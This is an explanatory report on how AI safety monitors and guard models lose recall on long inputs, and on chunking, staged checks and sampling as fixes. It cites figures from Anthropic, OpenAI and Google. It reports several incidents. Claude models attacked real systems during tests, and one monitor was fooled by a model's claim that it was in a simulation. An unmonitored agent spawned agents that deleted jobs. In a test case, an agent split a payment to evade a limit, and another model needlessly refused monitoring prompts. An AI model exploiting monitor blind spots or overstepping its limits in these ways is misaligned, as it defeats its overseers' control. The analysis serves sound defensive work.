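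In the subtler test, the models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they read the original record alone. They also did worse on the obvious actions in long records, and no model caught all of them.

The ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying miss rates. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, it can rise thirtyfold only if the monitor missed at most 3.3% of actions in the short records. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% in Anthropic's test, and a miss rate that high cannot rise even sixfold. A monitor with a large ratio may therefore have been excellent on short records, so an operator choosing between monitors should compare their recall at the input lengths the monitors will have to handle.

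Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless records, but they did not measure the rates precisely. One model could have a false positive rate of 0.2% and another 1.8%, and the second might catch more dangerous actions simply because it flags more readily. They therefore consider comparisons of one model across lengths more reliable than comparisons between models. Even comparisons within one model are reliable only if its false positive rate does not change much with length.

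Letting the models reason longer before giving a verdict usually raised recall. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the harmless activity came before the subtle misbehavior, and Opus 4.6 did not use all the extra reasoning it was allowed. Longer reasoning also uses more of the monitor's limited time and computation.

The instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring and told the monitor to check the whole record for anything harmful. A blocking monitor usually has an easier task, because it is given the specific action to judge. The losses may therefore be smaller for a check like the one in Claude Code, but an operator would have to test that. An adversary could also exploit the weakness, so average results on ordinary sessions are not enough to show that a monitor is safe to rely on.

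### Position, prevalence and the kind of harm

Detection also depends on where the harmful text is. In Chen and colleagues' tests, guard models caught harmful text in prompts more often at the start or end than in the middle. This advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. In replies, they caught it most often at the start, whatever the length. Martin and Roger found that frontier models also had the most trouble with misbehavior in the middle, especially without reasoning. In one test without reasoning, detection dropped to 5% when 500,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the misbehavior and 100,000 came after it.

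Monitors can also miss text at the end. The guard models' recall there fell from 55% for prompts of 16,384 words to 31% for prompts of 32,768 words. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that three small general-purpose models, versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, also did worst at the end. They gave each model a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. The short lists and the different task may explain why these models did so badly at the end. But a blocking monitor usually has to judge the newest action, which comes last, so its operator has particular reason to test that position.

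The same experiments show dilution when the harmful text is spread through the input. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences. Recall improved when they instead kept the length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Accuracy across harmful and harmless sentences was best at a harmful share of about 25%, because at higher shares the models wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. An operator who tests a monitor on mostly harmful inputs will therefore overestimate how often it catches a single harmful sentence in a long document.

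The share of sentences the models flagged as harmful stayed close to the true share even when they flagged many of the wrong sentences. Counting a monitor's alerts is therefore a poor way to check it, because the total can look normal while the monitor misses much of the harm.

Detection also depended on the kind of harm. Shown one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of openly offensive sentences but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones. Open harm was still easier to detect when the sentences appeared together in a list. A monitor may therefore remain usable on much longer inputs when the harm is open than when it is implicit, and a test made up of obvious cases would not reveal the difference.

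### Monitors that hold up and monitors that do not

Detection rates fall much less for some monitors than for others as inputs get longer. At 256 words, WildGuard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were within three percentage points of each other. At 32,768 words, WildGuard caught 0.09% of harmful inputs and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 68.9%.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a similar split in a different task. Seven models had to decide whether an AI service had given one customer another customer's data. Each model saw two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points of accuracy. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved, so guessing would score 50%.

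Average accuracy across the seven models declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would fail on long ones. Applying an explicit rule to long sessions may have been easier than searching them for any kind of harm, so the five steady models would not necessarily do as well in the other tests. An operator should therefore test a monitor on its actual task. When Xu gave the models only one run, their accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length because the evidence they needed was missing. A flat curve is a good sign only if the monitor is accurate at short lengths.

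Long inputs can also raise the number of false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* describes a test with records of an agent making bank transfers. Once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Such a monitor could keep its recall high by flagging nearly everything, so an operator also has to measure the false positive rate at each length.

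### Setting a usable limit

To find a usable length limit, an operator draws a recall curve, which plots the monitor's recall against input length. The operator inserts harmful cases of the kind the monitor should stop into harmless material of the kind that will surround them in practice, such as records of real coding sessions. The operator varies the input length and the position of the harmful case, and keeps the monitor's settings the same. Running the monitor on harmless inputs of the same lengths gives the false positive rate.

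The operator then sets a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate. The usable limit is the longest tested length for which the monitor meets both requirements at that length and at every shorter length tested. Checking the shorter lengths matters for models such as NemotronGuardV2, whose recall falls and then partly recovers as inputs get longer.

The table applies an illustrative minimum recall of 75%, with no maximum for false positives, to results that Chen and colleagues published for seven guard models at five of their eight input lengths. Lengths are in words and recall is in percent.

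| Guard model | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Usable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 16,384 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 4,096 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 | 1,024 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1,024 |
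| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | None |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | None |

The best monitor depends on the minimum. With a 75% minimum, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is usable on the longest inputs. With an 85% minimum, it falls below the minimum at every length, while PolyGuard meets it up to 4,096 words. Llama Guard 3 has a context window about four times as large as Qwen3Guard-Gen's, but it falls below the 75% minimum even at 256 words.

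PolyGuard falls short of the minimum by only 0.6 points at 16,384 words. The test had 2,200 harmful inputs at each length, so chance could move the result by about two points either way. An operator's own test will usually be smaller and less certain. With 200 harmful cases at one length, a measured recall of 80% could mean a true recall as low as about 74%. It is safer to compare the minimum with that lower figure than with the measured one.

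The table's recall figures are also averages over five positions, so recall in the worst position is lower. If harmful text could be anywhere in the input, the operator should set the limit using recall in the worst position. The limit must be in a unit that the surrounding program can count before it calls the monitor, usually tokens or characters. The curve can shift when the model, instructions or typical input changes, so the operator has to measure it again after any of these changes.

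Beyond the usable limit, an "unsafe" verdict may still be informative even though a "safe" one is not. Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict setting was 5.8 times as likely to flag a harmful input as a harmless one at 256 words, and 7.0 times as likely at 32,768 words, because it flagged fewer inputs of both kinds. Its "safe" verdicts lost most of their value over the same range, as a harmful input went from being about one-seventh as likely as a harmless one to pass as "safe" to being 70% as likely.

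It can therefore make sense to keep running a monitor on inputs beyond its usable limit, stopping those it flags and treating a "safe" verdict as an incomplete check. This matters most in a fail-open system, which would stop no harmful long inputs if it skipped the monitor on them. Qwen3Guard-Gen would still have caught a third of them at the greatest length. The approach does not suit WildGuard, whose errors on harmless inputs rose so much that stopping everything it failed to pass would block a great deal of legitimate text.

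## Splitting or repeating checks so that long inputs fit

When an input would exceed a monitor's usable limit, the operator can change how it is checked before resorting to the default. The operator can split the input, shorten it, or check a session while it is still growing, so that the monitor never has to read more at once than it reads well. A monitor that uses little compute can also read everything and send only the harder cases to one that uses more. All of these methods require extra computation or cause extra false alarms, and some miss certain kinds of harm.

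### Chunking

Chunking is the most direct method. For an input of *L* words and a piece length of *W* words, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Cut the input into *N* = ⌈*L*/*W*⌉ pieces, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Run the monitor on each piece separately.
3. Flag the whole input if the monitor flags any piece.

LiteLLM splits long inputs into chunks to fit Azure's 10,000-character limit. Chunking works because it makes a harmful passage a larger share of the text being checked. A 100-word passage is about 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but about 20% of a 512-word chunk.

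Chen and colleagues tested a refined version on six guard models. The monitor first checks the whole input, and the software splits it only if the monitor judges it "safe". The software takes the piece length, from 64 to 512 words, from a table of what worked best for each input length and type (prompt or reply). For some inputs, the table entry is not to split. The researchers filled in the table using 70% of their main test set and scored the method on the rest.

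Their score, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chunking raised the average F1 on the main test from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100. Most of the gain came on long inputs. F1 rose from 40.2 to 79.4 at 32,768 words, but only from 82.7 to 85.0 at 256 words.

Some models gained far more than others. The table shows the average change, in points, across the main test and four others, two of which measured recall instead of F1. It also includes attention sharpening, which changes how the model processes the input instead of splitting it.

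| Guard model | Chunking | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen had less room to improve, since both already scored above 80 on the main test. Qwen3Guard-Gen gained 4.9 points on that test, but its scores on two sets of long replies did not change, which suggests that the table reports its results on unsplit replies. YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because about 18 of those points come from a single test set on which the unaided model had given unreadable replies to 88% of inputs.

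Choosing the piece length by table added little, since one fixed length for every input produced 20.4 of the 21.8 points. An operator can start with a fixed length and skip the table.

The full method checks the whole input first. If the input passes, the method checks it again in pieces, each with its own copy of the monitor's instructions. It therefore processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check on 256-word inputs and 2.94 times as many on 32,768-word inputs. The pieces can be checked at the same time, so the wait need not triple if the operator has spare processors.

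### How false alarms add up

Splitting an input gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Let *f* be the monitor's false positive rate on one piece. A harmless piece passes with probability 1 − *f*. If errors on different pieces are independent, all *N* pieces pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, and the false positive rate for the whole input is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

A 32,768-word input splits into 64 pieces of 512 words. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it raises a false alarm on about 47% of harmless inputs of that length. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises one on about 6%. To keep the rate for whole inputs at 1%, the monitor could flag only about one harmless piece in 6,400.

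Longer pieces help limit false alarms because each input needs fewer checks. PolyGuard kept its recall above 75% up to 4,096 words, and an input split into pieces of that length would need only 8 checks. With a 1% false alarm rate per piece, about 8% of inputs would trigger a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to checks that fail. If one call in a thousand times out, about 6% of 64-piece inputs will lack a verdict on at least one piece. A fail-closed system would stop all of those inputs unless the software retried the failed checks. A system that ignored the missing verdicts would fail open on part of the text.

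False alarms also inflate recall for the whole input. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful pieces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a 64-piece input with one harmful piece, it will raise an alarm about 89% of the time, but the extra nine points come from cases where it flags only harmless pieces. Those alarms are still useful if the response is to block the input, but much less so if a person reviews only the flagged piece.

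Real pieces are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. Chen and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 14.2% on inputs that fit in one 512-word piece and 34.9% on inputs of 64 pieces. With *f* at 14.2%, the formula would predict a false alarm on practically every 64-piece input. The gap arose partly because the pieces differed in content. A few held a passage from a safety test set, and some of those sets are designed to provoke false alarms. The rest held the pre-screened Wikipedia text, so the false positive rate on ordinary documents probably rises faster with length than these figures suggest.

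Pieces of one document also share a subject and vocabulary. A monitor that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology handbook will probably flag the next page too, but the second alarm does no further damage because the handbook is already blocked. Clustered alarms therefore affect fewer inputs than the same number spread evenly. However the errors are distributed, the false-alarm rate for the whole input must lie between *f* and *N* × *f*, or 1% to 64% in the 1% example. Only a test on harmless long inputs can narrow that range.

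Very short pieces did worst. With 64-word pieces, a 32,768-word input needs 512 checks, and the measured false positive rate was 75.5%. Even with the piece lengths from the table, splitting raised the false positive rate on the main test from 16.9% to 29.4%. F1 still rose because more than half of the test inputs were harmful. In traffic where harmful inputs are rare, nearly all the additional alarms would be false.

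### Attention sharpening

Attention sharpening restores some of the attention that a harmful passage loses to filler, without splitting the input or needing to know where the passage is. A model normally gives each token a raw score *s* and an attention weight proportional to *e*^*s*. In the few attention heads that best pick out harmful text, sharpening divides the scores by a number τ below 1, so the weight becomes proportional to *e*^(*s*/τ). If a harmful token scores one point above a filler token, setting τ to 0.5 raises its weight from 2.7 times the filler token's to 7.4 times.

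Sharpening uses fewer tokens than chunking, at 1.5 to 1.8 times as many as a single check, and it raised the false positive rate only to 21.9%. But it recovers less performance on long inputs. On 32,768-word inputs, the best sharpening setting reached an F1 of 56.2, while the best fixed piece length reached 78.1. Sharpening too strongly can also reduce accuracy, as when setting τ to 0.1 in a tenth of the heads lowered F1 on 256-word inputs from 82.7 to 79.0. The operator also needs access to the model's internal workings, so sharpening can't be used on monitors that a provider hosts.

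### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking cannot detect harm that is visible only when distant parts of the input are read together. *Paranoid Monitors* includes a case in which an agent that is not allowed to make a $9,500 payment instead makes three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between. Each payment looks ordinary. In another case, the user restricts the agent to one budget category, and the agent later spends from a different one. A monitor that reads only the chunk with the payment does not have the restriction in its input. Missing context can also cause false alarms, since a command that looks dangerous may be what the user asked for 20,000 words earlier.

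Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two ways of screening conversations with Claude for help with weapons of mass destruction. One system checked prompts and replies separately, and the other read each reply together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the second, which cost 50% more to run. A lower rate for the second system makes sense, because some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt. But the counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference. At the first system's rate, testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

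Overlapping the pieces helps when chunking would split a passage between two of them. If each 512-word piece repeats the last 128 words of the piece before it, any passage of up to 128 words appears whole in at least one piece, but two facts 20,000 words apart still never appear together. For a 32,768-word input, this overlap raises the number of checks from 64 to 85 and the formula's false positive rate, at 1% per piece, from 47% to 57%.

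Overlap adds far less computation when the monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The preferred design averages the probe's scores over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. These windows overlap almost completely, but each one takes little extra computation because Gemini has already done the main processing. The numbers at each token also reflect the text before it, which would be missing if each piece were checked separately.

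When the researchers hid attack requests in very long code prompts, a probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of them. The windowed probe missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long inputs. Two designs that used the highest score of any single token missed none but flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long inputs. The researchers had set the alarm thresholds on short inputs, and at least one token is much more likely to exceed the threshold in a text of nearly a million tokens. Splitting inputs into chunks also causes more false alarms as inputs get longer, for the same reason.

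A separate check of the whole input can connect distant parts, provided the input fits in the context window. But the monitor's recall has already dropped at that length, so a "safe" verdict adds little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, starting with a whole-input check added at most 0.3 points. Nearly all of those tests put the harmful text in one place, though, so they could hardly have shown how much the check helps when the harm is scattered.

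### Summaries and shorter records

A summary can bring scattered facts close enough together for a monitor to compare them. In *Paranoid Monitors*, one model reads the whole record of an agent's session and writes a ledger of relevant facts, such as who received each payment. Another model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. On records longer than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a ledger gave malicious and harmless sessions almost the same average score. With a ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

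The ledger also prevented unexpected refusals. When asked to judge the split payments directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 80% to 100% of cases, apparently because it misread the question as a request for help with money laundering. A refusal leaves the check unfinished, so the system's default would have decided those cases. Haiku 4.5 did not refuse when asked to extract facts from a log.

To get these gains, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, so an operator would have to know in advance what to look for. The judging model also sometimes failed to recognize that anything was wrong when it saw only neutral wording, such as a plain list of payments. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder tasks. The model that writes the ledger still has to read the entire record, and any fact it misses never reaches the judging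 model.

Summaries of summaries avoid that long first reading when the material is many separate interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline monitor for Claude's computer use. One prompt summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into one context window, where a model looks for patterns across them. A single request to click a button could be a routine website test, but a long series of such requests might come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

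Anthropic staff compared interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. If 2% are incomplete, a report built on 300 summaries would include about six that left out something important. That is tolerable here because the report cites particular interactions and a person reads them before acting, whereas a blocking monitor acts without that review.

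Leaving out material by a fixed rule is more predictable than summarizing. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and command results to the record that Claude Code's classifier reads, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. A version with an even shorter record, containing only the commands, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

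### Checking a session as it grows

A coding session grows gradually, so the operator can check it along the way. Martin and Roger ran their monitors at several points in a session, each time on everything up to one of the agent's actions, so that a dangerous action would be near the end of the text in at least one check. More frequent checks caught more of the dangerous actions.

Claude Code's classifier works similarly, judging each action just before it runs. Anthropic showed it the same planted commands as the 1,053 paid testers, and it blocked 89% of the commands. Unlike the testers' rate, its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. This is consistent with Martin and Roger's result, although a session with about 50 approval requests is probably far shorter than their 800,000-token records.

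Repeated checks add false alarms, as chunking does. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors are independent. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, correct or not. Anthropic accepts this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful refusal. The same rate would be unacceptable if each refusal ended the session.

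The computation depends on how much each check rereads. Take a session of *T* tokens with a check every *k* tokens. If every check starts again from the beginning, the monitor processes

*k* + 2*k* + … + *T* = *T*(*T*/*k* + 1)/2 tokens.

A monitor that rereads the whole session at every check processes 32.4 million tokens for an 800,000-token session checked every 10,000 tokens, about 40 times the length of the session. With a check every 100,000 tokens, it processes 3.6 million. Reading only the new text takes 800,000 tokens however often the monitor runs, but this is chunking applied to a session, and the monitor cannot connect a new action with an old instruction.

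Prompt caching allows a compromise in which each check processes only the new tokens but can still draw on the old ones, because the server keeps the results of its earlier computation. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to check Claude's replies as it writes them. Caching saves computation only while the earlier text stays the same. Compacting a conversation changes its beginning, so the monitor has to process the compacted text from scratch.

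Martin and Roger also tried inserting a reminder after each of the agent's actions, telling the monitor to look for malicious behavior. They had noticed that a monitor could spot an obvious malicious action if the record stopped right after it, and a reminder at that point might have the same effect within a longer record. The reminders helped with obvious actions, but not with subtle misbehavior that had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on either side. This suggests that reminders direct a monitor's attention to harm it would recognize, and help less when the harm is hard to recognize.

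Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, did not solve the problem either. Martin and Roger trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on records of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on real sessions with one-line attacks inserted made the model much better at finding similar attacks, but its improvement on subtle misbehavior was too small to distinguish from chance. Training on artificial records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on who needed approval, made the model slightly better at finding the obvious attacks and worse at finding the subtle ones. The researchers think the training mostly taught the model to notice shell commands that looked out of place.

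Training on long inputs can work when the task is narrower. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe on long prompts, and it missed 1.3% of the buried attack requests. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, and their windowed probe, trained only on short prompts, came within two percentage points of that miss rate.

### Cheap checks that call in a stronger monitor

Every method so far makes the monitor do more work. A staged monitor reduces that work by running a quick check on every case and a check that takes more computation only on the cases the first one flags. The first check can raise many false alarms because the second check decides the flagged cases.

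Cunningham and colleagues measured how much compute successive versions of their system saved. In the table, 100 is the compute used by the separate prompt and reply checks.

| System | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One model reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
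| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

In the version with two models, the small one costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of exchanges to it. The average exchange therefore costs 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 of what the larger model would cost alone, and the small model accounts for 77% of that cost. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with one model reading everything, but more of the saving came from switching to a newer, more efficient model (a factor of 3) than from staging (a factor of about 1.8).

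Replacing the small model with a probe removed most of the remaining computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 46-layer model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. In December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the larger model. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the larger model's at 0.45. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

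These refusal rates show that false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but they don't measure recall. The evidence on missed harm comes from testers, who found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the version with the probe. A single finding is too little evidence to show that this version is safer than the one with two models.

Google's staged monitor passes inputs with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that this cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and made fewer errors, with a false alarm on ordinary text weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Results were best when about 8% of inputs went to Flash and got worse when more did. The margins of error are wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

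A staged monitor can catch only what its lightweight first check flags or passes to the stronger monitor, and that first check is most likely to fail on long inputs. If Google had used the probe that averages over the whole input, it would have given nearly every buried attack request a low score, and those requests would never have reached Flash. Cunningham and colleagues cut their data to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs, so their comparisons do not establish how the probes behave on much longer text. An operator can avoid relying on the first check for long inputs by sending every input above its usable length to the stronger monitor, whatever the score. The extra compute this takes depends on how much of the traffic exceeds that length.

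## Deciding what to check when compute or reviewers run short

A monitor that handles each input well can still receive more inputs than it has the compute to read, or raise more flags than people have time to review. Operators usually respond by sampling, which means checking only some of the inputs or actions. An action outside the sample goes ahead unchecked, with no error to trigger a default, so the system is fail-open for that action.

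Let *s* be the sampling rate and *r* the monitor's recall on what it reads. A blocking monitor that samples at random stops a share *sr* of harmful actions. An offline monitor finds the same share, but only after the actions have happened. Its benefit therefore depends on what people do next, such as repairing the damage or taking away the agent's access before it acts again.

### Coverage at Anthropic and OpenAI

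Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes how the company monitored its staff's use of Claude as of July 15. The blogger thezvi quotes a shortened version of the description in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates in a table. Anthropic used two offline monitors. One, Claude Opus 4.6, read only completions (the model's replies, including any commands it issues). The other, Claude Opus 4.8, read each completion with its prompt, which for an agent includes the session so far.

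| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Completion only | 100% |
| Other completions with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Requests from the most common coding agents where a command might have a serious effect | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other requests from programs, with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
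| All traffic | Prompt and completion | An additional 0.02%, applied inconsistently |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | 100% |

These rates applied to most of Anthropic's staff. The commentaries differ on whether the lowest rate applied to all traffic or, according to the security blog, to "all other traffic." Anthropic left some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, although it logged most of that traffic. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so current coverage is probably higher.

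Sampling applies to single requests to the model, not whole sessions. An agent's prompt repeats the earlier conversation, so an action that isn't sampled when it happens may still reach the monitor in a later prompt. That probably explains why, according to the security blog, about half of the tokens from agent programs reached the monitor that reads prompts, even though its highest random sampling rate was 25%.

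Researchers read only about 50 trajectories, or records of an agent's work, each week, after a second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarizes the rest. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, so if nearly all of those 50 records are false alarms, the researchers would have about 9,000 a week to read without it. But thezvi notes that in two cases the filter also removed most of the true alarms.

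The 0.2% rate attracted attention because of several incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The security blog states that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the incidents occurred in a third party's test environment and in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Both could be right if Anthropic counted requests from outside testers as "other" traffic, but the blog does not explain the connection.

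Sampling, even at a high rate, misses traffic that never enters the monitoring system. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A wrong setting can also remove traffic from review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, such a setting left contractors' chats without biological-weapons filters or any record of flags.

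OpenAI reported much higher coverage in March 2026. Its monitor, which then used GPT-5.4 Thinking, checked 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

The headline figure counts only coding traffic, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the system's scope as "standard internal deployments". The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. If the monitor skipped one action in a thousand at random, it would almost certainly still check an agent that misbehaved repeatedly, but an agent in an uncovered setup can misbehave any number of times without being checked.

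Coverage is also different from recall. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, but employees report only what they notice, so this is a weak test of what the monitor misses.

The 30-minute figure is the time until a case goes to a reviewer, who may not read it until later. Tarre also reports that the monitor reviews sessions after they end. If an agent does something harmful in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the review starts at least nine hours later.

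Anthropic's completion-only monitor read all the reasoning completions from its most common agent programs, and the 25% refers only to additional checks with the full context, so comparing it directly with OpenAI's 99.9% would be misleading. OpenAI still gave its monitor the full context far more often, which matters for detecting harm that no single action reveals.

### The chance of catching repeated harm

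A low sampling rate can still expose a model that misbehaves often. Suppose a model commits *k* harmful acts. The monitor reads each one with probability *s* and flags it, if it reads it, with probability *r*. Each act therefore escapes with probability 1 − *sr*. If the acts are independent, the chance of at least one detection, worked out like the false-alarm rate for a split input, is

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*

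Setting this equal to 50% and solving for *k* gives

*k* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *sr*)

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses a recall of 80% and the sampling rates from Anthropic's report.

| Sampling rate | Chance of catching a single act | Acts needed for a 50% chance | Acts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 4% | 17 | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 433 | 1,871 |
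| 0.02% | 0.016% | 4,332 | 18,722 |

The average number of acts up to and including the first one flagged is 1/(*sr*), which is 5 at a sampling rate of 25% and 625 at 0.2%. An offline monitor raises its first alarm only after all of those acts have happened.

Recall in the formula must be the recall of the whole process, including any later filter. If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful acts it reads and a filter then discards half of those flags, overall recall is 40%. With 25% sampling, it then takes 7 acts instead of 4 to reach a 50% chance of detection. With 0.2% sampling, it takes 867 instead of 433.

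In one of the summer's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the fictional target of a test, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked it over roughly 150 actions. Anthropic later ran part of its offline monitoring on the record of the attack, which flagged about half of the actions. If the monitor had read each action with a probability of 0.2%, the chance of at least one flag would have been about 14%, while at 25% a flag would have been almost certain.

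The same test shows why the formula can be too optimistic. In an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The misses had a common cause, so reading more of the same session would have helped much less than the formula predicts.

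Suppose half of all incidents are like the first, with a recall of 50%, and half are like the second, with a recall of 1%. Average recall is then 25.5%. For an incident with 20 harmful acts, all of which the monitor reads, using this average in the formula gives a 99.7% chance of detection. But the monitor would catch nearly all of the easier incidents and only about 18% of the harder ones, or 59% overall. Even the 59% figure depends on misses within an incident being independent. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the Mythos 5 incident at all.

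In such cases, a different monitor, or the same one with different information, may improve detection more than a higher sampling rate would. OpenAI runs several monitors on each record, including older models, which helps to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes.

### Why sampling fails for a single irreversible act

Sampling makes sense only if a model would misbehave repeatedly and people would have time to respond. A model that misbehaves in many sessions will eventually do so in one that the monitor reads, and people can then prevent the next attempt. Anthropic's Risk Report argues similarly, for reversible harms, that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic would probably notice at least one of them. Thezvi doubts this, partly because the early signs might look like the milder misbehavior that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

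Neither condition holds if a single act does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a secret. With *k* = 1, the chance of detection is *sr*, or 0.16% at a sampling rate of 0.2% and a recall of 80%. Raising the sampling rate to 100% would increase that to 80%, but an offline monitor would still report the act only after it had happened, and the operator would probably have noticed a deleted database without the report.

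A blocking monitor can prevent only the actions it checks. If it samples 25% of deletions with a recall of 80%, four out of five harmful deletions still go ahead. The operator therefore needs a blocking check on every irreversible action, or a restriction that makes the action impossible. Irreversible actions are usually a small part of an agent's work, so checking all of them may take fewer resources than checking a modest sample of everything.

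### Random, risk-weighted and per-session sampling

Random sampling gives every action the same chance of being checked. Nobody can predict which actions the monitor will read, and the results give an unbiased estimate of the share of all actions the monitor would flag. But when harmful actions are rare, nearly all the checks go to harmless ones.

Risk-weighted sampling, which Anthropic uses, gives more checks to actions that look more dangerous. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a simple rule flags 1,000 of them as risky. Ten of the 10,000 are harmful, and nine of those are flagged. If the monitor can check only 1,000 actions, a random sample would include one harmful action on average, while checking the flagged actions would cover nine.

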